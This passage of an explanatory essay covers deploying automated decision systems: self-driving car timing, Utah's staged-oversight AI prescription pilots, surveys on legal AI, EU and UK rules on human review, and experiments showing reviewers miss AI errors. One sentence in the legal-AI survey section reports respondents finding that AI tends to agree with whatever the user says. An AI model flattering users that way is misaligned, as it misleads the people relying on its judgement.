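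Kalra and Groves modelled 500 possible futures for self-driving cars, varying factors such as how fast the cars improved and how fast people bought them. In one future, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They improve with experience on the road, are about 90% safer by 2035, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on near-perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more and adopt them faster, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

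Those two futures are examples. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every future the researchers examined, and in the short term in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the study also considered waiting until cars were 75% better than human drivers, which again saved fewer lives in the long term.

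Much of the gain depends on the cars learning from the miles they drive. In the early-release scenario, they become nearly perfect five years before the cautious regulators would have allowed any to be sold. If simulation or small test fleets could produce the same improvement, waiting would cause fewer extra deaths. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles at the time, though RAND states that this did not influence the work.

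The industry then took a more gradual path than either future. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded it city by city. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo also reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The second figure means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

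An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Because companies must log scrapes that most people never mention, the researchers had to read the crash reports and judge which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported.

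These results have several limits:

- Waymo has not driven far enough for a firm conclusion about deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 37,000 deaths is a little over one per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents over Waymo's whole distance, and a difference of one or two could be chance.
- Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, in cities with little snow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways, which the driverless cars did not use during the IIHS study.
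- Driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.
- The average human driver is sometimes drunk, drowsy or distracted. Nobody has good figures for how far sober and attentive people drive, so a careful driver can't tell from these data whether Waymo is safer than they are.
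- Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars are well past the 10% threshold on the streets where they operate, and keeping them off those streets until they were perfect would have led to more injuries. The evidence does not support the same confidence in other companies' cars. IIHS also considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

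The argument against delay is weaker for contested decisions. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and more people die each year that safer cars are delayed. But a hospital that spends another year debating its kidney formula still transplants every kidney in the meantime. The delay only postpones the switch to a new way of allocating them, and people disagree about whether the new way is better. Conitzer's speed argument doesn't apply either, since a hospital can usually take minutes to decide, which would be too long for a swerving car.

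### Loosening oversight in stages

An institution rarely knows *p* or *c* before it starts using a system. It can find out by reviewing everything at first and relaxing the checks as evidence builds up. Utah began such a trial in October 2026, when it allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts one year and covers only topical treatments, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

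The attraction is convenience. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a service that starts at $4.99 a month and needs no office visit. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. Oversight then loosens in three stages:

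1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a human.

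To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

Acne is a sensible place to start because *H* is usually small. If everyone already knew how often the system was wrong, then by the break-even formula, paying two physicians to check every prescription for a cream would probably be a waste. Nobody knows that yet, and the early reviews are worth their cost mainly because they help to find out.

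But they provide less information than they seem to. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate all 100 would escape harm about 5% of the time. With 500 patients, the figure falls to about 0.6%. Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. The physicians approve a prescription that the system has already written, so automation bias may raise the agreement rate. A doctor and a machine can also make the same mistake.

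An earlier Utah pilot had higher stakes: since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. In April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to the health-care law firm Hooper Lundy's article *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The board objected partly because it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, as the state noted the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department describes its AI programme as a way to lift rules temporarily and collect data in a controlled 12-month setting, and stresses that an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology.

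The health-law scholar Michelle Mello thinks the Doctronic pilot deserves serious analysis, but she has concerns that lower error rates would not resolve. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, summarises them. The public has little information about how well the system performs, and nobody plans to evaluate it independently. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm, which leaves patients with much of the risk. Patients also lose a visit at which a doctor might have offered preventive care. The formula would miss that loss too, because the only benefit it counts from a reviewer is correcting the machine's errors, and a doctor who renews a prescription may notice an unrelated problem.

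Staged oversight works best when early mistakes do little harm and become visible quickly. An acne cream that irritates the skin does so within days or weeks. An error in choosing between patients A and B might take 15 years to show up, long after the hospital had finished all three stages.

### What people will accept

Regulators and companies usually weigh convenience against safety on the public's behalf. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues asked the public, surveying 488 people in Germany in June 2025 with quotas for age, gender and education. Everyone read a story about a tenant and a landlord who each ask an AI system for legal advice, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI system mediates the dispute without a human judge.

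Respondents then rated the statement that the benefits of the AI outweigh its risks, from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (fully agree). The average was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for mediation, just above the midpoint, and the answers varied widely. The two averages were nearly identical even though European Union law puts mediation in the high-risk category and legal advice in a lighter one. However, both uses appeared in the same story about a fairly ordinary rent dispute, and people might have answered differently about a criminal trial.

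In their own words, respondents most often worried about AI errors. For mediation, the second most common worry was the lack of a human element, such as empathy. The benefits they expected were mostly about convenience. For advice, they most often mentioned help with documents and procedure, followed by saving time and money. For mediation, they most often mentioned saving time. Fewer expected fairer or more neutral decisions.

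Many respondents accepted AI on conditions, for example that a lawyer checks its advice or that a judge makes the final decision in court. Some would use it for simple disputes but not complicated ones. One wrote that "you shouldn't leave decisions that go beyond normal technical applications to chips". Some supported AI because it could help people who can't afford a lawyer, while others feared that it would favour whoever was better at using it. Some trusted a machine to be incorruptible, but others had found that it tends to agree with whatever the user tells it.

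People who thought AI was fair were more likely to accept the risks. Each additional point on a five-point scale of AI's fairness went with about 0.3 points more acceptance. Acceptance was not significantly related to how fair people considered the German legal system, how much they said they knew about AI, or how often they used it. All the factors together explained only about 11% of the variation in acceptance.

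The survey asked whether benefits outweigh risks in general, but a break-even calculation needs to know how many extra wrong rulings people would accept for a cheaper or faster court. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that broad agreement on legal AI is unlikely for now, and that courts and advice services should offer it alongside human help. People who value speed could then choose the machine while others wait for a person, though both options would have to be funded. Such a choice works for advice, where each person can choose separately, but a tenant and a landlord in the same dispute would have to agree on who decides it. Some respondents argued that AI can never replace a human judge and that its use in the administration of justice should count as an unacceptable risk, the category that European law bans. Kieslich and colleagues don't endorse that view, but suggest that regulators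 could consider it if they redefine the risk categories.

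## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Whether human review is worth its cost depends heavily on how many of the machine's errors reviewers catch. European law has relied on human reviewers since 2018, but it doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. In experiments, reviewers often miss errors even when they have everything they need to notice them, and giving them an override button helps little.

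### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

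Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. If hospital software gave the kidney to patient A without anyone's approval, patient B could invoke it. If a doctor clicked "approve" first, the hospital could argue that the decision was not solely automated. Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that any nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of such laws, so organisations have a reason to add a reviewer who does nothing.

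The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Britain rewrote its version of the rule in 2025. *Humans in the Loop*, from LOTI, London's office for technology in local government, quotes wording that defines a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

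Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them, but it gives no right to the person affected. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) observes that this article treats human involvement as a protection against the harmful effects of algorithms. Overseers must be able to recognise the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. The European Commission originally proposed that they should fully understand the system's output. The final text more realistically asks for a proper understanding of the system's relevant capacities and limitations. A separate article requires employers and other users to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

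These duties were to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Nobody can yet enforce them against a company whose software screens job applicants.

### More than a rubber stamp

Green compared 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Those that call for "meaningful" oversight have broadly similar requirements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm's answer. None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely enough to determine whether a particular reviewer's oversight qualifies.

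*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that the reviewer needs practical power to act within the time available. Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the British government, was writing in a personal capacity. In the kidney case, a doctor reviewing the software's choice of A would need both A's and B's files, time to read them, and knowledge of what the survival forecast leaves out. The doctor would also need the freedom to choose B without getting into trouble.

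Under a cruder test in some official guidance, a decision counts as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. But if the machine is right 98% of the time, the reviewer ought to agree with it about 98% of the time, and a reviewer could pass the test by overruling the machine at random. The test should check whether the reviewer disagrees when the machine is wrong, which requires cases where the right answer is already known. Experimenters can supply these.

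### Errors in plain sight

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a grading error that they could check in a moment. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of its five answers correct or incorrect. For about half the teachers, the grade was too harsh, because the exercise had four correct answers and deserved an 8. For the others, it was too lenient, because the exercise had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. They registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

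When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an AI system had. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%, relative to the human label. The raw averages differ by only 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise, but a combined analysis found that the label mattered more for harsh grades than for lenient ones.

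The size of the remaining gap is at least as worrying as the 22%, which has attracted the most attention. The original grade was wrong by three points, and nearly half of that error remained even when teachers thought a colleague had given the grade. When the original grade was too lenient, more than 60% of the error remained under either label. Teachers were evidently reluctant to move far from the grade they were given, and the AI label made this somewhat worse. Carelessness may not explain the whole gap, since some teachers may have thought that a child with one correct answer out of five deserved more than a 2.

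The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, and little or no effect on the others. The differences between some of these groups are uncertain, but there is no sign that familiarity with technology makes people better reviewers. The researchers suggest that the effect arises because strictness makes an AI system look competent, but this explanation is less well supported. They asked about competence only after the grading, and teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader in both scenarios.

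The experiment used one hypothetical exercise per teacher, and the only incentive was a €0.50 charity donation. Real grading involves more ambiguity and fatigue, though a teacher who knows the student has more information.

Medical errors are harder to spot, and wrong advice can do more damage. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, this fell to 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced. We can treat these last two figures as rough catch rates. The lower one is below 24.5%, the break-even rate under which review did more harm than good in the earlier example.

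Doctors can also fail to learn from results. In an experiment reported by DHInsights, an AI system classified patients by their sensitivity to a treatment that had no effect. Patients healed just as often without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice, and they were no better than lay people at spotting the AI's mistakes.

### Errors that only show up as a pattern

A reviewer who looks at one case at a time may be unable to see some errors. If two job applicants are equally good, an employer can reasonably choose either. An employer who chooses the White applicant every time is discriminating, but none of the individual choices looks wrong.

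In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 American adults screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so picking three forced participants to favour one group or the other. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations and controlled their racial bias. They took the moderate levels of bias from tests of real language models and added extreme ones. The results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, were as follows.

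| AI recommendations that favoured White applicants | Rounds in which people mostly chose White applicants |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 100% | 90% |
| 0% | 9% |

People reproduced a moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly, whichever group it favoured, and resisted an extreme bias only slightly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant shifted towards them in some conditions.

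These participants came from an online panel, and most were not professional recruiters. Because the four main applicants were equally good, following the AI did not lead participants to a worse choice among them, and it would have been a sensible way to break a tie if the system had been unbiased. The experiment therefore tells us more about how easily an AI's bias gets past a reviewer than about whether reviewers would accept a bad candidate. The researchers excluded 345 of the original 2,300 rounds because participants had picked the unsuitable applicant, and another 429 because of a mistake in how often the AI recommended each group.

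Professionals with money at stake followed the AI much less, but its bias still affected their choices. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more by choosing those who had performed better. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, and the rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both.

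Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. They followed the discriminatory generic AI as readily as the fair one. They favoured women without AI, neither sex with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, because the professionals favoured applicants from their own country.

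Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. But a reviewer who distrusts a machine can still be swayed by its biases. If thousands of people each follow a biased recommendation a little more often than chance, the overall result is biased, even if each of them often overrules the system.

The contrast with the American experiment probably has several causes. The professionals saw applicants who really differed, and they had written down their own preferences before seeing the AI's. Adding up numbers is also unlike most jobs, so neither experiment shows how often recruiters follow such systems at work.

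### Are a person and a machine better together?

People who favour human review assume that a person and a machine have different weaknesses, so that each makes up for the other's. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments to test this. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination typically did worse than the better one alone in decision tasks, and in tasks where the AI alone outperformed the people. Where the people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both.

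Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. But if the pattern still holds, reviewers will worsen decisions more often as models outperform people at more tasks.

More recent work on radiologists helps to explain why. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came partly from the same image. If a radiologist and an AI system both mistake the same shadow for a tumour, their agreement should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

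In a 2023 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. The law mostly encourages pairing the two, because adding a reviewer is the easiest way to comply. Green concludes from the wider research that people tend to discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones. This is consistent with both these results and the mammography experiment, which seems to contradict them because its radiologists trusted the machine too much. Telling reviewers to trust the machine less would therefore help with some cases and hurt with others.

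### Why reviewers miss errors

Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. Green gives the example of police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct at three times the actual rate. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.

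Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone who reviews a very accurate machine is also looking for something rare. The break-even model assumed that reviewers would catch the same share of errors as the machine improved, which probably overestimated how many they would catch.

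Reviewers often lack the information they need. A reviewer who has only the data the machine used can do little more than repeat its reasoning. A recruiter who checks a shortlist can remove a weak applicant but cannot rescue a strong one the software left out. Reviewers may also never learn how their decisions turned out. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that without feedback they could not judge the AI's performance or their own.

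Time pressure makes careful checking harder. Wilson and colleagues set a four-minute limit to match real résumé screening, so participants had about a minute for each qualified applicant. Everyone had the same limit, so we can't tell from the experiment how much better they would have done with ten minutes.

People can lose skill when they rely on a machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find precancerous growths. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, using the AI weakened the centres' safeguard against its mistakes.

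Employers' incentives also influence reviewers. The HR and banking professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues saw themselves as representing their employer. They were unwilling to challenge its guidelines and put its interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. Only 13 people took part in the interviews and workshops, but their attitude is understandable, because reviewers who wrongly override the software have to explain why, whereas they can blame the software if they follow it.

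Finally, the machine's output affects what reviewers think about. Studies that Green cites found that judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a defendant's risk score. A ranked list can have the same effect. If software ranks kidney patients by years of life gained, A appears above B, and if it ranks them by years waited, B appears above A. In either case, a doctor who prefers the lower-ranked patient has to justify moving that patient up. Neither list contains a mistake, so a doctor looking for mistakes would approve either.

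### When the reviewer becomes an excuse

Green argues that weak review can be worse than none, because it makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. A government agency that admits its software is unreliable would normally have to improve it or stop using it. If the law allows the software as long as a person checks it, the agency can promise human review instead, and legislators and the public will worry less. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the output is likely to become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame and protecting the managers who bought the system and the company that built it.

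Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had objected to the sentencing court's use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the tool if they kept their discretion and received a written list of its known problems. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it may only inform decisions that judges would have reached anyway. To improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and then the court can't defend its use by claiming that it made no difference.

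Discretion doesn't reliably correct the scores either. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. Green counts such overrides as harmful. That is hard to dispute for the racial difference, but it is less clear for the extra detentions, because a judge who detains more people may have misjudged the risk or may simply weigh public safety more heavily against liberty.

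Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead of reliance on individual reviewers. It has two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a reviewer. In the second stage, the agency must publish its case, and it cannot use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the case and has approved it. Green opposes both a general ban on government algorithms and letting them run unsupervised.

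This would put the burden of proof on the people who want the system, which is sensible when nobody has tested it. Under Green's procedure, Utah would have debated AI prescription renewals before the pilot began. The main drawback is that an agency would have to justify a new algorithm but not the inconsistent officials it would replace, so a better system could wait years for approval. Public approval also needs its own procedure, and a poorly attended consultation could become another formality.

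### What makes review better

Green's evidence mostly concerns ordinary review, in which a person sees the machine's answer and can change it. Researchers have tested several ways to improve on this, with mixed results.

Warnings are easy to give but have little effect. According to research that Green cites, automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Gaudeul and colleagues told the professionals who had the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but those professionals followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. The generic AI also seemed to predict performance better, so ignoring the warning could be to their advantage. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the experiment with Greek teachers, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that teachers need to see how and when their judgement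 is likely to fail. Her team is developing a training programme but has not yet reported whether it works.

Letting people experience a machine's failures seems to work better than telling them about them. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated industrial plant, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some operators to rare faults in a decision aid during training. These operators later checked its advice more thoroughly, although not thoroughly enough. Only 24 people took part. In a related study, Wilson and colleagues gave some participants a test of their unconscious racial associations before they screened résumés. This raised the selection of applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the detailed comparisons was statistically significant.

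Another method is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants. Together these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but participants liked them less. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found a more serious drawback in an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. This independence helps only if the reviewers' own judgement is good. Deciding first also uses up most of the time the machine was meant to save, so it makes most sense for irreversible decisions.

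The best evidence for giving reviewers real authority comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores calls to a child-abuse hotline. A software fault made it show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges this as an exception to the general pattern. But the staff had more than authority, which American judges also have and often use badly. The staff had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had independent grounds for doubt.

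Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that institutions record overrides and look for patterns in them to find out whether reviewers are bringing in their own biases. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends showing people data on their own performance, giving them clear guidance on when to override, and monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. These suggestions are sensible responses to what the professionals said they lacked, but the experiment did not test them.

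Organisations can measure how well review works by seeding errors. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners see, and record how many they spot. A hospital or an employer could do the same with known mistakes, and withdraw them before they affected anyone. If a reviewer caught 30 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of roughly 14 percentage points either way. With 200 seeded errors, the margin would fall to about 7. Seeding also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers stay alert. The estimate will be too high if the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, and real errors that nobody has thought of are hard to imitate.

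To test reviewers of kidney allocation decisions, a hospital could plant a wrong blood group or a mistyped date of birth, but it could not plant a wrong choice between patients A and B, because there is no agreed right answer.

### Who answers for the system

British parliamentarians have reached a similar view of ordinary review. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry that received more than 70 written submissions. The report concludes, in a sentence Crick quotes, that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to make human involvement meaningful. The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system. Its special adviser was Karen Yeung, who wrote the warning about "totemic humans".

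The committee found that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. It asks for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator, advance approval for high-risk systems and bans on the most dangerous uses, rather than relying on better reviewers alone. The approval requirement resembles Green's proposal, though it would cover private companies as well as government. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

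*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a person in the loop. A bank that must answer for its software's losses has more reason to find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes than one that only has to employ reviewers. Accountability works better for lending than for transplants, because nobody can undo a transplant.

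## Does a group of people judge better than one reviewer?

If one reviewer misses many of a machine's errors, an institution can add more reviewers. It might do so because a group is right more often than one person, or because people the decision goes against have more reason to accept it from a group. Only the second reason, legitimacy, applies to the choice between A and B, because that choice has no agreed right answer.

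### The arithmetic of majorities

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose three people vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Each person is right 60% of the time, and one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Larger groups do better, but if each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right.

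| Members | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, but copying the same AI in half of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 62.4% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 60% |

The last column shows what happens if the AI is also right 60% of the time and each member has a 50% chance of copying it, and otherwise thinks for themselves. When the AI is right, each member has an 80% chance of being right, and a majority of 11 almost always is. When the AI is wrong, each member's chance falls to 30%, and the majority is right only 8% of the time. Most of the gain from having 11 members disappears. If everyone always follows the AI, the panel's decision is always the AI's, however many members it has.

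A more accurate AI would make this panel more accurate too, but the panel would still correct only 8% of the AI's errors, while one member deciding alone would correct 30%. Adding reviewers who rely on the same advice can therefore reduce the share of the AI's errors that get corrected.

People share mistakes even without AI, because they have similar training and look at the same evidence. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) combined individual cancer diagnoses into simulated committees. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and committees 70.5%. If individuals' errors had been independent, the committees would have reached 75.6%, so they achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

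The same experiment also provides a counterexample to the last column of the table. When participants had AI help during the task, a measure of their shared errors fell by nearly half, and voting improved their results more than it did without the help. The advice probably corrected mistakes that many of them would otherwise have made. Shared advice harms a group's judgement when it leads people who would have made different mistakes to make the same one.

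### Panels of people and machines

Machines tend to make different mistakes from people, so they are useful on a panel. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this on 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 answers from physicians and asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. Software then merged the answers, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and more accurate sources. The doctors never met and didn't see the models' answers.

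Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, while groups of five missed it in 22%. Part of this gain arose because a merged list drew on five people's suggestions, whereas a physician could enter a single diagnosis. The models missed the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. When a model missed it, one physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five 55% to 65%. One physician and one model together did better than either alone.

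Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The models' answers matched one another more than they matched the physicians' answers, especially when the models were wrong, so a panel of several models has less variety than you would expect from its size.

Four of the five models beat the average physician, and adding human votes improved the best model least. Since all five models date from 2023 or 2024, a doctor's vote would probably add less to a current one. The platform also selected cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they measured as an upper bound on the improvement in a real clinic.

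A panel can save human work by calling in a second person only when necessary. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also without AI advice, breaks the tie. This is a majority vote of three that skips the third vote when it could not change the result.

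The researchers simulated the procedure using more than 41,000 earlier decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, faked videos and reoffending. Compared with ordinary review, the separate votes were right 4.45 percentage points more often on average. The difference came from cases in which the person and the AI disagreed:

| Who was right at first | Ordinary review reached the right answer | A tiebreaker reached the right answer |
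|---|---|---|
| The AI | 34% | 71% |
| The person | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly stuck to their own view, whether it was right or wrong. The tiebreakers did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. But when the AI was wrong, they agreed with it slightly more than half the time, even though they had never seen its answer. Some cases evidently mislead both people and the AI, so having people judge without seeing the AI's answer does not make their errors fully independent. An institution that is especially worried about the AI's mistakes might still prefer ordinary review.

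The procedure also depends on competent people. If *h* is each person's accuracy, *a* is the AI's, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the procedure beats the AI alone only if each person is right more than 75% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that threshold rises to about 91%. In one of the datasets, people spotted fake hotel reviews little better than chance, and the procedure sometimes did worse than advice with an explanation. The procedure also needs a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for breaking ties.

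### When there is no right answer

Condorcet's theorem requires a correct answer, but when there isn't one, the same arithmetic can be used to measure how well a panel represents the public. Suppose 60% of the public would give the kidney to B. A panel of 11 people picked at random would choose B 75.3% of the time, though this has no bearing on whether B deserves the kidney. A panel is only a little more predictable than one person, since two such panels would disagree about the same pair of patients 37% of the time, compared with 48% for two individuals.

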